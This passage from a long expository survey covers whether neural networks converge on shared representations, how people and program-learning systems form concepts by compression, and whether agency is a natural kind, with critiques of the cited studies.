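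Removing the features that reappeared damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Together, though, they spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't pure noise. As with the learner given two rotated Gaussian factors, the autoencoder had recovered the subspace but not the individual directions within it.

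Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a network's activations about equally well yet share few features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data for autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features matched the reference's under a strict test. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

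Features can also carry over between language models with the help of adapters. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single autoencoder for four language models, with adapters that first map the models' activations into a shared space. For the same input, about 24 of the 32 active features matched between any two models. One feature responded to cardinal numbers, and another to nationalities. A fifth model, added after the autoencoder was trained, matched equally well. The result is good evidence that researchers can translate between the models' representations, but weaker evidence that the models organise their concepts alike, since the adapters helped align the representations.

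### World, human data or architecture?

If the alignment is real, at least for broad categories, the networks might have found the structure of the world, inherited the structure of human-made data, or started out alike because engineers built them alike. The theorems about natural latents don't settle which explanation is right, because they assume that both learners make the same predictions about the same observations. Nayebi's convergence result similarly assumes shared tests.

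Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, provide the most striking evidence that architecture makes networks similar. They compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then compared randomly initialised versions of the same models. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones. They didn't apply the shuffling correction, but the untrained networks also scored higher on shared neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), and chance would account for less than 0.01 of either of these scores. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training makes models less similar.

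A high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that networks share concepts. Untrained language models may look alike because they all pass on surface features of the text, such as which words it contains. Training may replace these with more useful features that differ more between models. Surface features can't easily explain why image and text models represent broad categories in similar ways, since a picture of a dog doesn't look like the word "dog". That similarity must come at least partly from the data or the world.

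Architecture also mattered in a test of networks that predict how simulated scenes change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of identical design on the outputs of different frozen vision networks. Over ten passes through the data, predictors based on the vision transformers SigLIP and MAE generally became more similar to a reference predictor based on DINOv2, another vision transformer. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than their vision networks, so they hadn't simply inherited the similarity. A predictor based on ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed the least similar. Poor performance can't fully explain this, because the ResNet-based predictor succeeded 76% of the time in a maze task, slightly more often than predictors based on three larger versions of DINOv2.

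Different networks may learn the same concepts because their training data comes from people. People take photographs at eye level, of things that interest them, and write about the same things. Nearly all of these things are larger than a grain of sand and smaller than a mountain, and change over seconds or years. Networks that learn from such records could agree on "dog" and "chair" because people had already selected and named dogs and chairs. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks causes similarity. Huh and colleagues themselves raise the related concern that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

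Their study of colour shows how hard it is to separate the world from human data. They placed colours closer together the more often the colours occurred together, once in images and once in text. Both arrangements roughly matched human judgments of which colours look alike. But both kinds of data depend on human vision, so they may not be independent evidence about light. Colour words describe what human eyes distinguish, and ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because those channels suit human eyes. Data recorded with a bee's colour vision might give a different arrangement.

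Higher alignment scores can't settle whether networks converge on the same concepts. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment doesn't establish what networks represent. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and respond to the horses in error, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks with this same state would be perfectly aligned in either case. To determine what the state represents, Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of the network uses it.

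A better test of the three explanations would vary the world, the data and the architecture separately. It could use two simulated worlds that contain the same objects. In one, an object's shape would determine how it moves, and in the other its colour would. Each world would have two datasets, one of clips that people chose and described, and one of unselected readings from the simulator's sensors. Training both transformers and convolutional networks on each dataset would give eight kinds of network. All eight would have to start from random weights, because a pretrained vision network such as DINOv2 has already learned from photographs taken by people.

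Researchers would then show every network the same still objects and measure which ones it represents as similar, using untrained networks and shuffled pairs as baselines. If the world drives convergence, networks from the first world should group objects by shape and those from the second by colour, whatever their architecture and even without human selection. If human data drive it, networks trained on clips that people chose should group objects the same way in both worlds, for instance because people describe objects by shape in either one. If architecture drives it, transformers should group the objects one way and convolutional networks another, regardless of training data.

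## Do people form concepts by compression, and do machines form the same ones?

Networks may pick up concepts from human-made data, and people could have formed those concepts by compression. If people look for short descriptions, they should learn a category more easily when a short rule defines it.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested this with drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen that divided all possible amoebas into members and non-members of a species. They then classified each amoeba from memory. Feldman measured a species' complexity as the number of feature terms in the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not".

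With three features there are eight possible amoebas, and listing four of them in full takes 4 × 3 = 12 terms. If those four are the ones with a large nucleus, the single term "large" replaces the list. If they are the ones with either none or exactly two of the features "large", "round" and "shaded", Feldman's shortest formula still has ten terms. In that case, knowing any two of an amoeba's features doesn't help to classify it, so a learner saves little over memorising the list.

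Across 41 logical types of category, people were less accurate when the shortest formula defining the category was longer. They were more accurate when the category had fewer members than non-members. These two factors explained about half of the variance in accuracy. Fass and Feldman (2002) found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that description length also accounted well for how people learn two-dimensional categories, including highly irregular ones.

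### Do people find the shortest rule?

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared the six possible types of category with three features and four members. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman's formula lengths match this order exactly. However, in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) found shorter formulas for some types, and the new lengths failed to predict the order. The table shows Feldman's lengths beside the corrected ones from *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013).

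| Type | An object is a member if it has | Feldman's length | Corrected length | Cases left after simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | no a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | both a and b, or neither | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | no b if it has c, and no a otherwise | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | at most one of a, b and c | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| V | a exactly when it has both b and c | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | none or two of a, b and c | 10 | 10 | 4 |

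Type III should be as easy as type II by the corrected lengths, but people find it harder. The predicted difficulty also depends on which logical words the formulas may use. If they may also use "one or the other but not both", types V and VI each need only three terms, yet people find type VI harder.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also describe an experiment in which people worked out how three switches controlled a light. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest possible in Boolean terms. Many used other terms, such as two switches being in the same position.

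Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think that people instead list a category's members and drop features that make no difference. If a disease causes fever and a rash, with or without a headache, people merge the two cases into one, fever and a rash. The number of cases that remain, shown in the last column of the table, explains 57% of the variance in Feldman's data, although it predicts a tie between types II and III. Dropping irrelevant features is a form of compression, and it avoids the search for the shortest formula, which is computationally intractable in general. The evidence therefore fits approximate compression that takes little computation better than it fits ideal compression.

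A formula's length depends on the vocabulary it is written in, just as a program's length depends on the programming language. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) used this to infer which vocabulary people have. They taught people more than 100 concepts and compared their learning with the predictions of different sets of basic operations. The best match was a rich set with redundant operations, including "for all" and "there exists", rather than the smallest set that could express every concept. People may therefore prefer short rules in a vocabulary that is larger than necessary.

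### Concepts as programs

A learner can shorten its descriptions by adding to its vocabulary. Suppose it describes drawings with programs that move a pen. A square needs only a short program that repeats "draw a line, turn 90 degrees" four times. A face needs a much longer program, unless the learner already has names for programs that draw eyes, a nose and a mouth. On this view, a concept is a program that other programs can use, and library learning means building a stock of these programs.

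Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that learns such a library by repeating four steps:

1. Search for programs that solve a set of tasks, most of which consist of a few examples of inputs and outputs.
2. Rewrite the solutions in equivalent ways to expose code that they share.
3. Name a shared piece as a new primitive if this reduces the combined description length of the library and the solutions.
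4. Train a neural network to guess which primitives a task needs, using past solutions and practice problems made from random programs. Then search again with the larger vocabulary.

Suppose a learner has to write two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number. Each program needs 12 symbols to go through the list and 3 for the arithmetic, so together they take 30. If the learner names the shared code "map", it writes those 12 symbols only once. Each program then needs four symbols, one for the name and three for the arithmetic, and the total falls to 20. With only one task, naming the code would have raised the total from 15 to 16.

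The new name also makes later searches faster. Without "map", a program to triple every number takes 15 symbols, so the learner has to find it among 10¹⁵ strings. With "map", the program takes four symbols, and there are only 11⁴ = 14,641 strings of that length. But the name slows the search for programs that don't use it, because it adds an option at every step. If such a program has 15 symbols, the learner now has about four times as many strings to search.

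DreamCoder discovered "map" from these two tasks by comparing about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs. In another experiment, it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists. The sorting program made five function calls. It would have needed 32 in the starting vocabulary, and finding that version by brute force would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

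Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that stored whole solutions instead of shared parts. DreamCoder itself solved more new tasks in every domain, which is good evidence that compression, not just a growing memory, made its library useful. But people chose its tasks and starting vocabulary. In one test it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, including a common pattern behind gravity and electrostatic force. It started with arithmetic and operations on lists, and its data were already numbers, so it never had to find the relevant quantities in raw observations. Later systems keep the basic idea. For example, *VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries that combine reusable code with theorems about what the code does.

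### Compressing the past or preparing for the future?

DreamCoder names a piece of code because it has already been useful. A person might save something after using it once if they expect to need it again. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this.

Participants had to copy black-and-white patterns on a 10×10 grid. They started with six simple shapes, such as a diagonal line and a triangle, and seven operations, such as adding two shapes together or reflecting one. They could save anything they had built as a "helper" and use it in later patterns. The researchers recruited 30 people for each of two experiments. According to the paper's appendix, they excluded four from one experiment and five from the other for disengagement, although the main results list all 30.

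In one experiment, most of the 14 patterns extended an earlier pattern, so participants had good reason to save finished patterns. The other experiment had 16 patterns in groups of four. Each group was based on a hidden shape, h, which participants never had to copy by itself. One pattern in the group was h plus another shape, one was h minus that shape, one was the overlap of the two, and one was an inverted h plus that shape.

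The researchers scored a helper by multiplying its size by the number of solutions that use it. Suppose h has a size of 5, and adding another shape to it gives a pattern of size 7. After this first pattern, h scores 5 and the finished pattern scores 7, so a learner that counts only past solutions saves the finished pattern. Over all four patterns, h scores 20 and the finished pattern still scores 7, so a learner that expects to reuse h should save it immediately. The learner that counts only past solutions can save h after the second pattern, when h scores 10.

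Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people with six models:

| Model | What it saves | Completed both sequences? |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing | No |
| Greedy | The finished pattern | No |
| Probabilistic | Random intermediate steps | No |
| Retrospective compression | Pieces that best shorten past solutions | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 without history | Whatever functions it chooses to write | Yes |
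| GPT-5.2 with history | The same, after seeing earlier patterns | Yes |

People copied 92% of the patterns correctly in the experiment with successive extensions and 82% in the one with hidden shapes. Their correct solutions took about four steps on average, compared with about nine for programs without helpers. The main test measured how much the most common helpers would shorten the solutions to the entire sequence, including patterns still to come. People's helpers were close to the best possible choice in both experiments. Those from retrospective compression were also close with successive extensions, but with hidden shapes, people's helpers beat those of every model tested.

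Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people compress the tasks they expect. Their result counts against the specific retrospective algorithm they tested, but they did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so they have not shown that one would match people's choices. They also pooled the participants' most frequent helpers, which filters out individual mistakes, and compared the result with a single run of the retrospective algorithm. People may also have noticed h because it was visually striking, without predicting anything. GPT-5.2 ran on a low reasoning setting, so its results are weak evidence about what stronger models would save.

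### Categories in people and language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with those of more than 40 language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped each model's embeddings of the items into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models up to a hundred times larger.

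The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether "robin" was closer than "penguin" to "bird" in each model's embeddings. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. This test is narrow, because a model may be able to identify the more typical bird even if its embedding distances don't reflect typicality.

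To measure the trade-off between compression and detail, Shani and colleagues used the score

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its category's centre)

I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. A lower score means a better trade-off, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve useful detail.

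But the method nearly guarantees this result. The researchers made the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that tries to minimise the same squared distances used in the score. They also scored the human categories using the model's distances. Suppose a model places four items on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11. K-means groups neighbours together, with an average squared distance of 0.25. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, the average is 25, even though I(X;C) is one bit in both cases. People could have a good reason for their grouping, or see different items as similar, and still get a worse score.

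Human categories look more efficient when researchers measure them against human perception. According to *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the colour words of human languages come close to the best possible trade-off under the information bottleneck. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied the same analysis to pronoun systems, words like "this" and "that", and grammatical tense. Colours may be a special case, but these studies make it hard to argue that human categories are inefficient in general.

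Shani and colleagues could not test closed models because they needed access to embeddings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models, including some closed ones, by their answers. In one task, the models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 dimensions of meaning. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. When the models had to come up with properties of words on their own, the best reached only about 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.97. The models could largely reproduce human judgments about dimensions that the researchers supplied, but they named different properties than people did when they had to choose. Stronger models have appeared since that test in May 2026, so the gap may have changed.

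### One plan for many mazes

Animals can also reuse the structure of a task when its details change. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by El-Gaby and colleagues in which rodents searched a maze with nine wells for rewards. The rewards appeared at four locations in a repeating order (A, B, C, D, then A again). The locations changed from one block of trials to the next, but the cycle stayed the same. After finding D in a new arrangement, the animals quickly headed for A. They could not have learned this route from the new arrangement alone, so they must have reused something from earlier ones.

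Psychologists call such a reusable structure a schema. It resembles a library function that takes the four locations as inputs. One schema covers all 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to place the four goals. Some cells in the rodents' medial frontal cortex tracked progress towards the next goal wherever it was, while others responded to particular combinations of goal and place. This is evidence that the brain's representation of the abstract task is partly separate from its representation of the locations.

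Van de Maele and colleagues built a simulated agent that works this way. One level of its model handles movement through the maze, another learns the cycle of goals, and a separate mapping connects the two. In a new arrangement, the agent keeps the cycle and relearns only the mapping. It outperformed agents without a schema, including some trained on more data. One agent without a schema learned a separate cycle for each of two arrangements. The simulation also produced activity patterns similar to those in the rodents. However, the researchers built the separation between goals and places into the model, so the simulation doesn't show that an animal would discover it by compressing its experience.

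### Different principles or different purposes?

The differences between people and machines don't necessarily mean they learn by different principles. If people do save helpers for future patterns, they may still be minimising description length, but for the tasks they expect rather than the tasks they have solved. When future tasks resemble past ones, both methods lead to the same concepts.

The lack of a body can't explain all of the differences either. In Shani and colleagues' typicality test, the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe and most encoder models, such as BERT, correlated with human ratings at about 0.25 to 0.40. Most models that generate text one word at a time were below 0.15. None of these models has a body, so something else made some of them more like people. Shani and colleagues point to training objectives, since the models with higher correlations learned to represent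 words, while the others learned to predict the next word. These groups also differ in training data and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

The amount of training data seems to matter too. Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian and found that larger models matched the human categories better, although size made no consistent difference in English. They suggest that only the larger models had seen enough text in the other languages.

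Agents with different purposes would form different concepts even if they learned by the same principle, because an agent's tasks determine which distinctions it has to keep. Someone who picks fruit needs to know which fruit is ripe or poisonous, but a language model needs these distinctions only when they affect the text. To separate the effects of purpose from those of the learning principle, researchers would have to give people and machines the same experience and the same tasks. The pattern-copying experiments came close, because people and GPT-5.2 received the same patterns in the same order with equivalent tools. However, the people saw pictures while GPT-5.2 read grids of zeros and ones, and their prior experience differed.

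## Is agency a natural kind or a description that observers find useful?

Explaining a learner's concepts by its purposes assumes that we can tell which systems have purposes. On the 8×8 screen this is easy, because whoever wrote the program decided which part of it presses the buttons. Elsewhere, people call bacteria, firms, markets and chess programs agents, and disagree about thermostats. "Agent" is itself a concept observers use to describe what they see, so we can ask whether it shortens the description and whether it matches anything in the source, just as we can for "row".

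### What makes a kind natural?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as an example of a natural grouping. "Culinary vegetables" and "cars manufactured in Germany" reflect what people care about rather than how the world is organised, though they are not arbitrary groupings.

Essentialists hold that each natural kind has an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else has. All gold atoms, and no others, have 79 protons. Such kinds have sharp boundaries. For example, there is no element between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18.

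For Quine, kinds are categories that support induction. A stone is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" is a good guide to the next one. Quine's standard is liberal enough that he counted positively charged objects as a kind, which groups a uranium nucleus with a jumper rubbed with a balloon.

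Richard Boyd's account lies between these two. It treats a kind as a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, though a member may lack any one of them. For example, very few people are taller than 2.5 metres, partly because extreme height brings disorders that make it harder to have children and pass the trait on. On this account, a species can be a natural kind even if its boundaries are vague.

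A learner that compresses its data would also look for Boyd's clusters. Suppose things come in two equally common kinds, and the kind sets ten yes-or-no properties, each with a 5% chance of an exception. Recording the properties one by one takes 10 bits per thing. Recording the kind and then the exceptions takes 1 + 10 × 0.286 ≈ 3.9 bits. The majority of any five properties identifies the kind 99.9% of the time, so the kind is very nearly a natural latent. Someone who has seen five of the properties can therefore predict the other five, which is the induction Quine wanted.

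Carl Craver objected that people partly decide by convention where one mechanism ends and when two mechanisms count as the same. Matthew Slater would drop the mechanism and require only that the cluster of properties be stable enough to support induction. John Dupré accepts many overlapping classifications as equally real, such as the botanical and everyday ways of grouping lilies.

### Real patterns

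Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) uses compression to define when a pattern is real. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that takes fewer bits than copying them out, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples are printed frames of 900 dots showing alternating black and white bars obscured by random errors. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the errors takes about 730 bits, so using the bars saves 170 bits, minus the bits needed to describe them. Listing the number of each wrong dot would instead take about 2,200 bits, so a pattern can be real even if an inefficient code fails to compress the data. If half the dots are wrong, no code based on the bars saves anything, and the pattern no longer exists. The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett also required projectability, meaning that the pattern must carry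 over to new data.

Dennett applied this to beliefs and desires. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it does what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. He imagined a chess computer built from gliders and other patterns in the Game of Life, on a grid of about 10¹³ cells. An observer who realises that the grid is playing chess can often guess its next move without having to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

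This example doesn't quite fit Dennett's definition. The starting grid and the update rule already determine everything that will happen, so "it plays chess" doesn't shorten an exact record. The description saves computing time, but it introduces some errors and loses nearly all detail. Epiplexity describes this saving better than description length does because it includes a time limit. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also challenges Dennett's step from compressible data to real high-level patterns. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, which requires that a short program be able to translate the physical system into the pattern. This would rule out using an enormous lookup table to interpret a rock as playing chess.

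Dennett also thought that two conflicting patterns could be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute different beliefs to Ella, and each predicts her choices correctly 80% of the time. They disagree in a fifth of cases, and each is right in half of those. In Dennett's view, there need not be a deeper fact about which beliefs she really has. A third observer who kept both interpretations could predict her slightly better, because Brown and Jones are right 87.5% of the time when they agree, but would have no single account of what she believes.

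### A thermostat under four accounts

Consider a thermostat that turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

The intentional stance works without any knowledge of a system's insides. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, but nobody could work this out by tracing light and nerve signals. Dennett distinguishes the stance from astrology on the grounds that people who bet on bad interpretations lose. The stance adds little for the thermostat, because "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is hardly shorter than the switching rule and is less precise. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection to a related definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, on which an agent is a system whose behaviour can be compressed with the help of an objective. They object that there is almost nothing to compress if a system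 has only a few possible behaviours.

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a more demanding account in 2009. As Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) summarise it in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, an agent must have individuality (it distinguishes itself from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (its activity starts within it) and normativity (it determines its own goals or norms). The account's main strength is explaining why a goal belongs to the system and not to an observer. A bacterium that stops repairing its membrane soon ceases to exist, so some conditions are bad for it regardless of any observer. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. The thermostat fails the normativity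 condition because a factory made its casing, a user chose its temperature, and it lasts just as long in a cold room.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, and the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with a probability of 30%. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will set off to the left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

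This account excludes accidental success, which a test of actual behaviour can't do. Under it, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether its design process is included. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep turning it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same usually holds for a network with fixed weights and the process that trained it. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. By the same reasoning, an insect with a fixed reflex is an agent only when considered together with natural selection.

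Wentworth wants to derive agency from a system's physical details. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. A slower process resets the number of phosphate groups when the sugar level stays constant, so the number indicates whether the level is rising or falling. The bacterium keeps swimming if the level is rising, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction if it is falling. Biologists say that the bacterium gathers information and pursues food, but their models contain only chemical reactions, and nobody knows how to derive the goal from the reactions. A method for deriving it would show that the goal is as much a part of the system as temperature is of a gas.

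Wentworth uses "agency" as the name for a cluster of concepts, including world models and optimisation, which he expects researchers will have to work out together. Ideal markets are already a counterexample to the familiar argument that a trader whom nobody can exploit must be maximising some utility function. These markets can't be exploited either, but they need not have a utility function, because their prices depend on which traders grew rich along the way.

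No finished test of this kind exists for the thermostat, but natural latents allow a partial one. Temperature records from two days both reveal the thermostat's setting and may have little else in common, so the setting is roughly a natural latent. However, two pots of boiling water in one kitchen also stay at the same temperature, about 95 °C at an altitude of 1,500 metres. Both cases have a stable quantity, so the test can't distinguish regulation from boiling.

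### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference, a set of choices that they consider arbitrary. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency into four properties and argue that each depends on such a choice.

- **Boundary.** A person's stick may count as part of the person or of the environment. A learning program's random number generator may be inside or outside the agent.
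- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the output "20 degrees" can have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed table of responses gives different outputs for different inputs, but the table itself never changes. Either fact can decide whether the system counts as adaptive.

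The argument about goals is the strongest, because it rests on a mathematical result. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. The argument about boundaries is weaker. Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to define its own boundary, so that no observer would have to draw one, whereas Abel and colleagues require only that it have a boundary. Abel and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold under any reasonable definition, but they have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

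Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depended on a reference frame, it would be a feature of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of the system. But velocity also depends on a frame, and it isn't a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone can convert one number into the other by adding or subtracting 30, and observers in both frames agree about how fast two passengers are approaching each other.

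Agency can depend on an observer's frame without being subjective, provided that descriptions can be converted between frames, as velocities can. Descriptions of an agent's boundaries sometimes can be. An observer who considers only the thermostat and one who includes its designers will get different answers from Kenton and colleagues' test, but each can work out why the other is right. Descriptions of goals are harder to convert. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person's thoughts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which convert exactly. Dennett rejected the comparison because rival interpreters can make different predictions about the same person, and then no conversion can make them agree. If he is right about such cases, attributions of goals are less objective than velocities.

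Abel and colleagues suggest that the intentional stance could serve as a rule for choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. Under this rule, we would not attribute a goal to the rock, because doing so adds nothing to the law of gravity. But the choice of frame would then depend on the observer's computing power, since an observer who could simulate every molecule of a bacterium could predict its behavior without mentioning food. Even an objective frame-dependent property need not define a natural kind. Velocity is such a property, but things that move at 30 metres per second have little else in common.

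### Is agency like personal identity?

Derek Parfit argued that there is no fact about whether someone is the same person over time beyond facts such as how their memories and character are connected. "Same person" is a convenient summary of these connections, but it can fail when they don't hold together. Agency may be a similar summary of how a system maintains its boundary, processes information, models itself and selects actions. People usually do all of these, so the summary works well for them. An artificial system may do some without the others, and calling it an agent may then lead people to expect abilities or motives that it lacks.

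Treating agency as a natural kind also encourages people to see every real agent as an imperfect version of an ideal utility maximiser. The usual argument for that ideal is the money pump, a series of trades that returns a person with inconsistent preferences to where they started, but poorer. But the argument assumes that people can rank every pair of options. Someone who has no ranking between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can avoid the pump by refusing any trade that isn't a clear improvement.

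One reply is that this criticises a theory of rationality, and many accounts of agency don't mention utility. Another is that the answer depends on what "kind" means. If a kind needs a sharp boundary, agency probably isn't one, but neither are most categories in biology. By Quine's standard, agency counts as a kind if it supports good predictions. The comparison with Parfit doesn't rule out agency being a kind in Boyd's sense, because a species is also a summary of properties that usually go together.

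Evolution gives us reason to think that agency is such a cluster. Natural selection favours organisms that can sense, move and get what they need, and reinforcement learning rewards something similar in machines. If both processes keep producing systems with the same group of abilities, the grouping is not just a habit of human thought. But both often produce solutions that are only good enough, so they are better evidence that agents are bundles of useful heuristics than that they are ideal maximisers.

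Biologists have a similar dispute. In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that the idea of agency in all organisms is theoretically unsound and has no support in current biology. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologist Sonia Sultan replies that biological agency involves no conscious desire and is a testable hypothesis. The philosopher Samir Okasha says in the same article that "agency" is often a fancy name for the ability to respond flexibly.

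Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, distinguish two questions that this dispute conflates: whether agency is part of the world in the way that mass is, and whether explanations need it. They answer no to the first and yes to the second. Following Kant, they argue that rational beings can't avoid seeing organisms as agents, but that this doesn't make agency a physical property. Their claim covers all rational observers, but so far it can be tested only on people and on machines that learned from people.

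### Can anyone measure agency?

Several recent proposals try to replace the argument with measurements. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, set three conditions for a system with state S, action A and next state S′:

1. Choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the state doesn't fully determine the action.
2. Effect: I(A;S′|S) > 0, so the action makes a difference to what happens next.
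3. Predictive asymmetry: H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′) is not zero, so predicting forwards and backwards leaves different amounts of uncertainty.

The asymmetry was close to zero for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and −0.56 for trained networks that made a simulated cheetah run. Hafez and colleagues also measured the information shared between (S,A) and S′ as a fraction of H(S) + H(A) + H(S′), which was 0.48 for the pendulum and 0.33 for the cheetah.

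These figures are weak evidence of agency. The asymmetry always equals H(S′) − H(S,A). If the system's statistics are steady over time, S and S′ have the same entropy, so the asymmetry is −H(A|S). The third condition then repeats the first, and any steady process without actions scores zero. Random systems also pass. Suppose a lamp switches between on and off whenever a coin lands heads. The coin provides one bit of choice and one bit of effect, the asymmetry is −1, and the shared fraction is 1/3, the same as for the cheetah. The thermostat fails because the temperature and the heater's current state determine what it does, and a chess program that never plays at random would fail too.

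Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with the system's own past activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, although not all of them are. The paper puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and thermostats with "bang-bang" feedback control in Class II, so neither type is an agent. But this measure also needs a choice of frame, because the line between Classes II and III depends on how we describe the system. A learning network is in Class III if we treat its weights as part of its rule, since the rule then changes, but in Class II if we treat them as memory that a fixed procedure updates.

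In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) propose a thought experiment in which something is moved to a random place within its normal environment. It passes the test if it can still maintain itself and reproduce. A single gene generally fails because it needs to be positioned next to the cell's copying machinery. Many cells can survive the move, at least for a time. An organ fails unless a surgeon reconnects it, while a whole hive can pass, as beekeepers routinely move them. Some pieces of DNA can copy themselves to new places in the genome only if other pieces supply the necessary proteins, so whether they pass depends on what else is in the cell. Passing makes something only a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron add that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computing than detailed ones, but may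 leave out something critical.

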